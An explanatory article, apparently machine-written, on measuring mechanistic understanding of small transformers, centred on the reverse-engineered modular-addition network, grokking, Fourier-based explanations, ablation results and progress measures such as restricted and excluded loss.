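# Measuring Mechanistic Understanding of Small Transformers

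## What is measured, and the terms needed to measure it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the outputs are good, and nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network follows. Researchers sometimes examine the weights and claim to have found that procedure. Such a claim is called a mechanistic explanation. It describes how the network's weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it produces for a given input) compute the output, in enough detail for someone else to test.

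Researchers have not agreed on how to test mechanistic understanding. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the lack of standard evaluation among its persistent problems. Different methods use incompatible metrics, many papers report hand-picked examples, and many never compare their findings with a simple baseline.

The word "progress" also covers two different things. A network makes progress during training, as its weights move towards a working mechanism. Researchers make progress afterwards, as they explain more of the trained network and get more of it right. A score for one doesn't measure the other, because a curve can climb smoothly during training even if nobody understands the network, and a researcher can understand a finished network without knowing how training produced it. The sections "Tracking a known circuit during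 training" and "Tracking training without knowing the circuit" concern the network's progress, and the others concern the researchers'. The running example, a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) that adds two numbers modulo 113, involves both kinds of progress. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) first explained the trained network and then used the explanation to examine its training.

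### Inside a one-layer transformer

Addition modulo 113 means adding and keeping the remainder after division by 113. So 60 + 20 is still 80, but 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

Nanda and colleagues trained their network to read three symbols, *a*, *b* and an equals sign, and produce the answer at the equals sign. The 113 numbers are arbitrary labels, and nothing in the input marks 5 as the neighbour of 4, so the network has to learn any relation between them from the training examples.

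The network first uses an embedding, a lookup table, to turn each symbol into a list of 128 numbers. It adds a second list that depends on the symbol's position. Four attention heads then move information between positions. At the equals sign, each head computes how much weight to give each of the three symbols and copies a mixture of their contents in those proportions. The result goes to a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with 512 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The unembedding then converts the neurons' outputs into 113 logits, one raw score for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. "One-layer" means that the network has a single round of attention and MLP; large language models have many such rounds.

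Training lowers a number called the loss. For this task, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer, averaged over examples. A network that spreads its probability evenly over all 113 answers has a loss of about 4.7, and one that is certain and right has a loss of zero.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30 per cent of them, about 3,800, and kept the rest as test data, which they did not use to adjust the weights. They also applied weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if the training loss keeps pushing it back up.

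A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that someone claims carries out a given behaviour, such as two of the four heads and the neurons they feed. Researchers usually test such a claim by ablation. They replace part of the computation with zeros, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on another input, and observe how the output changes. Transformers suit ablation because, as Barez and colleagues explain, each head and each MLP adds its output to a shared running total, the residual stream. Researchers can remove one contribution from the sum and leave the others in, although later components will then respond to an altered input.

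### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained somewhat larger transformers, with two layers and about 400,000 weights outside the embedding, to fill in the blanks of arithmetic tables. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data. The network got nearly all the training questions right within 1,000 steps. On the held-out half, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly everything right. The loss on held-out questions rose from around step 100 to step 100,000, as expected of a network that is memorising, and then began to fall for good. Power and colleagues called this late improvement grokking.

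With plenty of training data, the curves for training and held-out questions moved more or less together. The long delay appeared when the network had close to the minimum data it needed to generalise at all, and it grew quickly as data were removed. When networks learned to compose permutations of five objects from 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing another 1 per cent of the data lengthened the median wait for generalisation by 40 to 50 per cent. On one of the harder formulas, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorised, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

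The role of weight decay in grokking appears to depend on the set-up. Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most other changes they tried, but they switched it off for their famous division run to show how late generalisation can begin. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking in their one-layer network without weight decay or a similar pressure on the weights.

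Later work found grokking beyond arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, which has no heads or neurons that could form a circuit. A late jump in accuracy is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a network has learned an interesting algorithm, and someone has to examine the network's internals to find out.

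Small arithmetic tasks make that feasible. A researcher can run all 12,769 questions and know the network's accuracy exactly, whereas with a language model one can only estimate it from a sample. Correct procedures for the task are also short enough to write down and compare with the network. Power and colleagues point out that a single graphics processor is enough for the experiments. When they plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition, the numbers lay around a ring, which suggested that there was structure to find. Nanda and colleagues later established that their own network adds by rotating around circles, which is a correct way to add modulo 113 but not one a programmer would be likely to write.

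### Progress that the loss does not show

Grokking looks sudden partly because of how people score it. Accuracy depends only on whether the correct answer's logit is the highest, so an answer that climbs slowly from last place to second counts as wrong the whole way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a proposition that if a benchmark reports 0 until a smoothly rising score reaches some threshold and 1 from then on, the reported number jumps even though the underlying score does not.

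That cannot be the whole explanation, because the loss has no such threshold and can also stay flat for a long time. The idea of a hidden progress measure comes from a case of this kind. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sparse parities. The input is a string of *n* values, each +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the values at *k* fixed positions, which the network has to find. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 candidate triples. The task is hard because the product over any wrong set of positions matches the correct output exactly half the time, the same as guessing, even if only one position is wrong.

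Many types of networks, including small transformers, solved the task anyway. In most cases the error stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then dropped abruptly.

Barak and colleagues give several reasons to think that training is not a blind search that eventually gets lucky, though it looks like one. A blind search is more likely to first succeed on its first try than on any particular later one, but they saw no early successes in a million random trials. Runs that started from the same initial weights took similar times even when the training examples differed. Very wide networks did not finish proportionally sooner, as they would if each extra neuron ran a separate search.

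Their theory supplies a better account. Take a single neuron whose weights all start at 1, and consider the gradient, the quantity that determines how training pushes each weight. Averaged over all inputs, the gradient for weight *i* is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot x_i \cdot \mathbf{1}(\textstyle\sum_j x_j \ge 0)\,\big],$$

where *y* is the correct answer, *x*ᵢ is the input at position *i*, and the last factor is 1 if the inputs sum to zero or more and 0 if they do not. Since *y* is itself a product of inputs, and any input times itself is 1, multiplying *y* by *x*ᵢ removes a factor when position *i* is one of the relevant ones and adds a factor when it is not. What remains is a product of k − 1 inputs for relevant positions and of k + 1 inputs for irrelevant ones. The shorter products correlate more strongly with the sign of the sum. Barak and colleagues call the difference a Fourier gap.

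With five inputs and a hidden pair, for example, the average push is +3/16 on each of the two relevant weights and −1/16 on each of the other three. In larger problems the gap is tiny, and the noise in any one batch of examples can be larger than the gap. But the push repeats at every step, so as long as the gradient stays close to its initial value, the total push grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the total noise grows only with the square root of that number.

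This reasoning told Barak and colleagues what to plot: the largest distance that any single weight has moved since the start of training,

$$\rho_t = \max_i \,|w_{t,i} - w_{0,i}|.$$

The quantity rises while the loss is flat, and the rise is clearly distinguishable from random noise. The loss starts to fall only once the relevant weights have grown larger than all the irrelevant ones.

The proof requires a special choice of initial weights and very large batches, but in the experiments training succeeded with other initial weights and even with one example at a time. Some very wide networks with polynomial neurons had no flat stretch and improved visibly from the beginning.

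Definitions of a progress measure differ. Barak and colleagues accept any function of the training state that helps predict how long convergence will take, and they warn that this admits trivial cases, such as the number of steps taken so far by a program that works through a fixed list of candidates. Their own ρ has a related weakness, since it records that some weight has moved a long way but not which one. Under Nanda and colleagues' stricter definition, the measure should vary more smoothly than performance, move before the sudden change, and have a causal link to it. In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) formally define a progress measure as any quantity that shows whether the phenomenon has occurred. Test accuracy would qualify, so a measure can meet this definition without giving advance notice. More usefully, they object that researchers had shown that earlier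 measures track grokking without adequately explaining why. In what follows, a progress measure is a quantity that changes smoothly during training and moves before a sudden change in performance.

Barak and colleagues derived their measure from theory. Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a trained network and used restricted and excluded loss to measure how much of its performance came from the mechanism they had found. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) observes that both approaches rely on the known algebraic structure of the task.

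### Questions for a judge

An explanation of the network that adds modulo 113 should match the network's behaviour. When everything outside the proposed circuit is ablated, the circuit should give the same outputs as the full network, including any mistakes.

A judge has to intervene inside the network to tell whether it uses a proposed algorithm, because different algorithms can produce the same outputs. For example, a table that lists all 12,769 answers and a procedure that rotates around a circle give the same output for every possible input.

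The explanation may account for the winning logit but not the other 112, or describe most of the neurons well and omit the rest. It is hard to know whether these omissions matter without measuring how large they are.

Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a proposed circuit with random sets of components of the same size. This is a sensible minimum, but a random set is easy to outperform. It is harder to rule out a second plausible explanation that is incompatible with the first and gets the same scores on the same tests.

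## Reverse-engineering a transformer that adds modulo 113

Nanda and colleagues kept their one-layer network small so that they could interpret it, and they left out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most transformers include. They trained it for 40,000 epochs with weight decay set to 1. Each update used all of the training questions, so each epoch, or pass through the training data, was a single training step.

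The network memorised its training questions early and could answer nearly all the held-out ones after about 10,000 epochs. The evidence in this section is about the fully trained network. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026) re-ran the public copy in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* and confirmed that it gets all 12,769 questions right, with an average loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

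Neel Nanda said on the podcast AXRP that he studied the weights for a week and a half before he saw what the network was doing, then needed another week or two to refine his explanation. He and his colleagues call the network's method the Fourier multiplication algorithm.

### Adding by rotation

Addition modulo 113 is like turning the hand of a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks. Adding 100 and 50 means turning the hand 100 marks from the top and then 50 more. The hand passes the top once and stops at 37, the correct remainder. No separate step is needed to find the remainder, because a full turn brings the hand back to where it started.

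The hand can also move *k* marks for each unit, so it goes round *k* times as the number runs from 0 to 113. This *k* is the frequency. The number *a* corresponds to the angle *w*ₖ*a*, where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113. The network represents the hand's position by its coordinates, cos(*w*ₖ*a*) and sin(*w*ₖ*a*).

The embedding supplies these coordinates for both inputs at a few frequencies. As Nanda pointed out on AXRP, the network only has to learn 113 values of the sine function, not the function in general, and a lookup table can store any 113 values equally well.

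Call the two angles θ = *w*ₖ*a* and φ = *w*ₖ*b*, so that their sum is *w*ₖ(*a* + *b*). The attention heads and the MLP combine the two rotations into one, using the identities

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi,$$
$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\,\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\,\sin\varphi.$$

(The paper misprints the first identity, with cos(*w*ₖ*a*) twice.) This is the hard step, because it multiplies a quantity that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*, and a network mostly computes weighted sums. The section "Using an explanation to prove a bound on accuracy" covers how the neurons do this.

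Finally, the network scores each candidate answer *c* by turning the hand back by *c* and checking how close it comes to the top:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c).$$

No further multiplication of inputs is necessary here. Each *c* has its own output, so cos(*w*ₖ*c*) and sin(*w*ₖ*c*) can be fixed weights. The logit for *c* is a weighted sum of these cosines over the frequencies in use:

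$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The trained network uses *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Suppose for simplicity that all five weights αₖ equal 1, and consider 100 + 50 again. For the right answer, *c* = 37, *a* + *b* − *c* is 113, so each hand has made a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1, giving a score of 5. The table compares this score with those of three wrong answers (small differences in the totals are due to rounding).

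| Candidate *c* | Off by | *k* = 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

An answer that is off by 16 is the strongest wrong candidate, and it still trails by 2.41.

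A single frequency would also give the right answer the highest score, but only by a small margin. With *k* = 14 alone, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. Because 113 is prime, choosing a different *k* changes which wrong answers come closest, but they still score 0.998.

The size of the gap matters because probabilities depend on differences between logits. For the right answer to be a thousand times as probable as the runner-up, its logit has to be about 6.9 higher. One cosine would need a weight of roughly 4,500 to produce that difference. Five cosines need a weight of only about 2.9 each, because different frequencies have different runners-up and the sum lowers them all relative to the right answer. Weight decay therefore favors using several frequencies.

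### Evidence from the weights and activations

To check whether the network works this way, Nanda and colleagues used the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. A list of 113 numbers has 56 distinct frequencies plus a constant. They treated each of the embedding's 128 coordinates as such a list, with one value per input number. The embedding had sizable components at only six frequencies, whereas an arbitrary lookup table would need all 56. The later parts of the network made significant use of only five of the six, called the key frequencies. The heads' attention and the neurons' activations also rise and fall in regular waves as *a* and *b* change, and the logits are built almost entirely from products of sines and cosines at the key frequencies.

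Periodic weights suggest that the network computes with waves, but they don't show how it uses them. The pattern is also easy to miss if the inputs are plotted in the wrong order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the analysis to a transformer that multiplies modulo 113. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents, so the task is equivalent to addition modulo 112. The waves in that network's embedding run along the exponents rather than the usual order 1, 2, 3.

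The weights that connect the neurons to the logits give more specific evidence. Nanda and colleagues cut the skip connection that lets information bypass the MLP, and accuracy stayed the same, so they treated the logits as depending only on the neurons. A single 113 × 512 table of weights then links the neurons to the logits. The table could carry up to 113 independent quantities, but it carries approximately ten, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency (its rank is about 10). The part of the table that these ten don't reproduce has less than 0.55 per cent of the table's overall magnitude.

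The algorithm specifies what the ten quantities should be, and Nanda and colleagues could measure them. For *k* = 14, the quantity that the table multiplies by cos(*w*ₖ*c*) was mostly 44.6 times the product of the two inputs' cosines, minus 43.6 times the product of their sines. The identity for cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) requires this subtraction with equal coefficients, and the measured coefficients are very nearly equal. The other nine quantities matched about as well. This is stronger evidence than periodicity, because a network that used the same waves for some other purpose would not need balanced coefficients.

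Individual neurons also fit the account, but less neatly. Nanda and colleagues approximated each neuron by a combination of nine terms at one frequency: a constant, the sine and cosine of each input, and the four products of a sine or cosine of one input with a sine or cosine of the other. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency accounted for over 85 per cent of the variance in the neuron's activation. The other 79, about 15 per cent, have no good single-frequency description. The 44 neurons assigned to *k* = 14 affect the logits almost entirely through the sine and cosine at that frequency.

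The attention heads are simpler. The share of attention that each head gives to the first number is close to one half plus a wave in *a* minus the same wave in *b*, and this formula explains about 98 to 99 per cent of the variance. Two heads use this attention pattern to form products of waves. The other two seem only to amplify the embedding's waves. Nanda and colleagues tentatively suggest that they do this because weight decay keeps the embedding small.

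### What variance explained measures

Much of this evidence takes the form of a fraction of variance explained. If *y* is a quantity in the network, such as a neuron's activation on each question, and *ŷ* is what the explanation predicts for it, the fraction is

$$1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2},$$

where *ȳ* is the average of *y*. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction that always gives the average scores 0. For the ten quantities that feed the logits, the scores ran from 93.2 to 98.2 per cent. For the logits themselves, Nanda and colleagues fitted only the five weights αₖ, and the resulting formula explained 95 per cent of the variance across more than 1.4 million logits. Few explanations of any neural network are this compact.

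Still, the figure depends on how variance is calculated. Fuentes and colleagues centred the logits separately for each question and report 96.9 per cent for the same network and five frequencies.

The fraction also doesn't show where the errors are. A formula could score about 95 per cent by fitting 95 per cent of the questions perfectly and explaining nothing about the rest, or by being slightly off on every question. One could comfortably predict the network's answer to a given question only in the second case.

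High accuracy also doesn't guarantee a high score. Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on a network they had trained on 80 per cent of all the questions. It had two key frequencies, 38 and 41, and got more than 99.95 per cent of held-out questions right, but the cosine formula explained only 63.9 per cent of the variance in its logits, so something else shapes over a third of that variance.

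### What the ablations showed

A component can fit a formula closely without mattering to the output. Nanda and colleagues therefore replaced parts of the network with the formulas that approximate them, or removed those parts, and measured the loss again.

| Change to the network | Loss | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ | |
| Replace the 433 well-fitted neurons by their formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ | +3% |
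| Make attention a linear function of its scores | 2.12 × 10⁻⁷ | −12% |
| Keep only the ten directions that feed the logits | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ | −50% |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ | −70% |
| Keep only the cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) parts of the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ | −77% |
| Replace the logits by the five-cosine formula | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | −80% |
| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else in the neurons | 5.27 | worse than guessing |

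They also removed frequencies from the logits one at a time. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it at all.

Removing the ten directions from the neurons gives a loss of 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.7 from guessing. Removing everything else does much less damage. These results show that the network depends on the ten directions and needs little besides them.

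The ten directions also show that the size of a part of the network can be a poor guide to its effect on the loss. Keeping only those directions removes a remainder with less than 0.55 per cent of the weight table's size, yet it halves the loss.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results when they trained four more networks that differed only in their random starting point. Removing the key frequencies raised the losses to between 6.5 and 11, while keeping only those frequencies lowered them from a little over 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

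### Other networks, other frequencies

The frequencies varied between networks. One of the four extra networks used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used only 40, 44 and 53. The frequencies can also differ between runs with the same seed, configuration and data split. In 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public replication of the modulo-113 task, one run ended up with 6, 21, 26, 34 and 44, and a later run with identical settings ended up with only 21, 26, 34 and 44. 575-lab attributes this to slight differences in GPU rounding between sessions, which compound over 40,000 steps.

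So the explanation is a template in which the network adds by rotation at a few frequencies, which a researcher has to identify separately for each network. Nanda and colleagues found that the template fitted every network in their study that was trained with weight decay and generalised, including two-layer transformers and networks for addition modulo 53 and 109. With two layers, however, the share of logit variance explained dropped as low as 84 per cent. When they replaced weight decay with dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training, the embeddings were no longer concentrated on a few frequencies. Other researchers have since described a variant called the Pizza algorithm, which the section "Ruling out rival explanations of the same behaviour" covers.

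The template also does not explain why training finds it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not discover waves just because they can represent modular addition. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a partial explanation for two-layer networks, in which the initial size and phase of each wave determine which frequency comes to dominate each neuron.

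### When the approximation beats the network

Five of the replacements in the ablation table lowered the loss, by 12 per cent for attention and by half or more for the others. These reductions are discrepancies between the explanation and the network, since a perfect copy would have left the loss at 2.41 × 10⁻⁷.

Nanda and colleagues think that the approximation strips out noise, which Nanda described on AXRP as cleaning up on the network's behalf. They think the network first memorised the training questions and later learned to rotate, and that remnants of the memorisation still slightly disturb its outputs. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* gives this view some support. In the two-layer networks it studies, weight decay gradually prunes the unused frequencies and leaves a cleaner set of waves. If this view is right, the explanation describes the mechanism that generalises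 and omits only the remnants of memorisation.

But the improvements are very small in absolute terms. On average, the original network gives the right answer a probability of about 0.9999998, and keeping only the key frequencies raises that to about 0.9999999. Both versions must answer every question correctly, since a single mistake would push the average loss above 5 × 10⁻⁵. When Nanda and colleagues cut the skip connection around the MLP, the loss rose three- to fourfold, but they disregarded the increase because the starting value was so small. That seems reasonable, but by the same reasoning a 70 per cent fall from that starting value can't count for much either.

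Part of the gain may also come from the way they edited the network. To keep only the cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) parts of a neuron, they collected its activations on all 12,769 questions and filtered them all at once. This includes averaging the activations over the 113 questions that share an answer, which removes errors specific to individual questions. The network cannot do this because it processes one question at a time. Nanda conceded on AXRP that the procedure is "reasonable to take issue with". The same objection does not apply to keeping only the ten directions, which can be done for a single question in isolation. That edit halved the loss, a smaller improvement than the 77 per cent reduction from filtering the neurons.

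*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) shows that an idealised version of a network can be far more accurate than the original. Swaroop trained networks with one hidden layer and no attention to add modulo 97, and deliberately corrupted some of the training labels. With 30 per cent of the labels wrong, the networks got an average of 0.40 per cent of held-out questions right, worse than guessing. He then extracted one frequency and three phases (the starting points of the waves) from each neuron, discarded everything else and rebuilt the networks out of perfect waves. The rebuilt networks scored 95.8 per cent. He did the same with networks trained on uncorrupted labels, at the moment they had finished memorising. Those networks scored zero on held-out questions, and the rebuilt versions scored 85 per cent.

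Swaroop concludes that the algorithm is already largely present during memorisation and that grokking sharpens it. The phases do carry information, because the same procedure applied to random weights performs no better than guessing. But the rebuilt network does not accurately describe how the original behaves, since it is nearly always right and the original is nearly always wrong. Some of the rebuilt network's success also came from the rebuilding itself. When Swaroop kept the amplitudes and biases that the memorising networks had learned, the rebuilt versions scored only 37 to 63 per cent, compared with 67 to 86 per cent for the idealised versions.

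A further problem is that high accuracy after a replacement didn't show which description of the weights was correct. At the end of training, the input weights of his uncorrupted networks were close to square waves, which jump between two values. Smooth cosines misdescribe those weights, but networks rebuilt with cosines scored 99.96 per cent, against 99.92 per cent with square waves and 99.98 per cent for the original networks.

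Nanda and colleagues' network is a much milder case, since the original and the approximation agree on every answer, but Fuentes and colleagues found that its MLP differs measurably from the ideal operation. The ideal operation combines two rotations by multiplying two complex numbers, which would map a tiny circle of inputs around a point to another tiny circle. The trained MLP typically mapped the circle to an ellipse about 1.9 to 2.6 times as long as it was wide. It also flipped orientation, as a mirror does, at 1 to 21 per cent of the sampled points, depending on the frequency.

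These measurements involve inputs that never occur, because the network only receives 113 fixed embeddings. Fuentes and colleagues consider their results consistent with the rotation algorithm, which does not cover the points between those embeddings. They also found almost no relation between the distortion and how strongly the network favored the right answer on individual questions, although they tested this at epoch 9,400, when the network could answer only about half of the held-out questions. The algorithm therefore describes what the network does with the numbers 0 to 112 and should not be taken as a description of how the MLP treats every possible input.

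The balanced coefficients and the collapse in performance when the ten directions are removed are strong evidence that this network adds correctly because it uses rotation. The lower losses add little to that evidence. They show that the key frequencies are enough to do the task, which is a fact about the algorithm as much as about the network. The five-cosine formula does not account for about 5 per cent of the variance in the network's logits, and its better performance without that 5 per cent does not explain what the 5 per cent is.

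## Tracking a known circuit during training

Ablations that test an explanation of a trained network can also be applied to earlier versions of it. Nanda and colleagues used two of them throughout training to see when their network began to add by rotation and when it stopped relying on memorised answers. They call the resulting measurements restricted loss and excluded loss.

### Restricted and excluded loss

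Both measures start from the logits, and someone can compute them at any point in training as follows.

1. Run the network on all 12,769 questions. For each candidate answer *c*, the logits form a table with 113 rows (one per value of *a*) and 113 columns (one per value of *b*).
2. Use a two-dimensional Fourier transform to rewrite each table as a sum of 12,769 terms. Each term is a wave in *a* multiplied by a wave in *b*, and either wave can be a constant.
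3. For restricted loss, keep the constant term and the products of a sine or cosine of *a* with a sine or cosine of *b* at the same key frequency. There are four such products per frequency, so 20 in all. Set everything else to zero. For excluded loss, set the key-frequency terms to zero and keep everything else.
4. Add up the remaining terms to get new logits, and compute the loss from those.

The four products at each frequency contain the waves in *a* + *b* that the rotation algorithm needs. They also contain waves in *a* − *b*, so the filter covers slightly more than the algorithm needs.

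Nanda and colleagues measure excluded loss on the training questions. A network can get those right either by memorising them or by rotating, and removing the key frequencies disables only the rotation. Measuring excluded loss on held-out questions would reveal little, because a network that has only memorised already has a high loss there. They don't say which questions they use for restricted loss, but they compare its curve with the loss on held-out questions. The training data alone isn't enough to compute either measure, because the transform also needs the network's outputs on held-out questions.

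Before any circuit exists, the network should behave like a pure lookup table. Suppose the table gives the right answer to each training question a logit of 20 and every other answer a logit of zero. Its contents are spread thinly over all the frequencies, so deleting five of them lowers the right answer's logit only to about 19.5, and excluded loss stays close to zero. The same deletion would ruin the predictions of a network that used rotations to compute its answers.

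Restricted loss for the same table is about 4.2, a little better than the 4.7 that comes from guessing. The memorised answers are correct sums, so they contain a faint trace of the addition pattern, which the filter picks up by pooling all 12,769 questions. The filtered table would give the right answer the highest logit on almost every question, including questions it has no entry for. A real memorising network also produces arbitrary logits on held-out questions, which would obscure this pattern. One plot in the paper's appendix shows accuracy, not loss, with only the key frequencies kept, but high accuracy after filtering is weak evidence of a circuit. A loss far below 4.2 is much better evidence because it requires large waves at the key frequencies.

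Nanda and colleagues also tracked two cruder quantities. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, measures how unevenly the weights are spread over frequencies. For *n* sizes sorted from smallest to largest, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (2i - n - 1)\,x_i}{n \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i}.$$

This measure is 0 if all 56 frequencies are equally strong and about 0.91 if five are equally strong and the rest are absent. It was computed for the embedding and for the matrix that maps the neurons to the logits. The other quantity is the sum of the squared weights.

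Computing the Gini coefficient requires less knowledge of the circuit than computing restricted loss, but the result can be misleading. Networks trained with light dropout had coefficients of only about 0.2 for the embedding, yet their accuracy on held-out questions was around 99.6 per cent.

### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues divide the main run into three phases.

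| Curve | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Low |
| Held-out loss | High | Flat | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Gini coefficient | Roughly flat | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |

In the middle column, the ordinary losses barely change for 8,000 epochs, but excluded loss rises, so the network is coming to depend on the key frequencies for questions it had already memorised. The sum of squared weights falls smoothly during this period and more steeply during cleanup, which is why Nanda and colleagues think weight decay drives both phases.

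Accuracy jumps late because the network adds the two mechanisms' contributions to each logit. On a held-out question, rotation raises the right answer's logit, and the remnants of memorisation raise various wrong ones. Suppose rotation gives the right answer a lead of 10, but memorisation adds 12 to a wrong answer. The network gets the question wrong, even though the rotation circuit alone would have got it right. If the figures change to 11 and 10, the network gets it right. All the held-out questions depend on the same two mechanisms, so the network starts getting many of them right at about the same time.

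The boundary at epoch 9,400 is less sharp than it looks in the table. The network that Fuentes and colleagues tested at that point could already answer about half of the held-out questions, so part of the rise in accuracy happened in the phase before cleanup. The boundaries, which Nanda and colleagues drew from the shapes of the curves, describe the run reasonably well but probably shouldn't be read as moments when one process stopped and another began.

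The general pattern held in other runs. The four extra networks finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, then went through the other two phases at different times. The network trained without weight decay never grokked, and its excluded loss never rose. This is some evidence of the causal link that Nanda and colleagues require of a progress measure, since the circuit and the jump were both absent. But removing weight decay affects every weight in the network, so the experiment doesn't isolate the circuit as the cause.

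### Choosing the frequencies in hindsight

Computing either loss at epoch 3,000 requires the five key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found in the weights of the finished network. The curves therefore track the network's progress toward the circuit it finally learned, and nobody could have drawn them during training.

A partial fix, given in a footnote, is to compute excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and plot the highest. The resulting curves are broadly similar. This method doesn't require the finished network, but someone still has to know that the network will use waves to add.

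More seriously, the measures treat any other circuit as noise. If the network had used frequency 20 for a few thousand epochs and then dropped it, restricted loss would have discarded that circuit and excluded loss would have counted it as memorisation. The sixth frequency in the finished embedding might be a leftover of this kind, although nothing shows that later parts of the network ever used it. The highest-of-56 version would detect an abandoned frequency if it had been the most important one at the time.

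Nanda and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. Their measures apply to small networks on one task, and finding them took a lot of manual work. The measures also can't predict when the jump will come, because nobody knows the critical value of restricted or excluded loss. A rising excluded loss at epoch 5,000 is a sign that something is under way, but an observer could not have used it to predict that the jump would come at epoch 9,400 rather than 20,000. The section "Tracking training without knowing the circuit" covers measures that avoid the first limit.

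### Why the network changes circuits

The curves show one mechanism replacing another but not why training should bother, given that the network already gets every training question right. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose a cause. A network with perfect training accuracy can still lower its loss by making its logits larger, and so its answers more confident. Larger logits usually need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Training minimises the total

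$$\text{loss on the training questions} + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,P^2,$$

where *P* is the overall size of the weights and α is the strength of weight decay. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. When two circuits both answer the training questions, training can reduce the total by strengthening the more efficient one and shrinking the other.

On this account, grokking requires that a network can learn both a generalising circuit and a memorising one, that the generalising circuit is more efficient, and that training builds it more slowly. To check that these conditions are enough, Varma and colleagues simulated a network made of two fixed lookup tables, in which training changed only the strength of each table. One table was right everywhere, and the other was right on the training questions and confidently wrong elsewhere. With all three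 conditions met, the held-out loss fell late, as in grokking. When they made the generalising table less efficient, the held-out loss never fell. When both tables learned at the same speed, it fell immediately.

Varying the amount of training data makes the theory testable. A memorising circuit has to store every additional question, so it should become less efficient as the data grow, while a generalising circuit already answers the new questions and should be unaffected. There should be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient, and below it training should tend towards memorisation. Nanda and colleagues had sketched a similar argument in an appendix, but Varma and colleagues drew predictions from it and tested them, mostly on one-layer transformers that add modulo 113.

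They first measured efficiency directly. They trained some networks on random answers, so that these could only memorise, and others on large datasets, so that these mostly rotated. They checked that over 95 per cent of the size of the rotating networks' logits came from the waves. The memorising networks needed larger weights to produce logits of a given size when they had more questions to store, but the rotating networks did not. The comparison assumes that memorising random answers takes weights about as large as memorising true sums does. The results also varied a lot between random starting points, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than the rotating ones.

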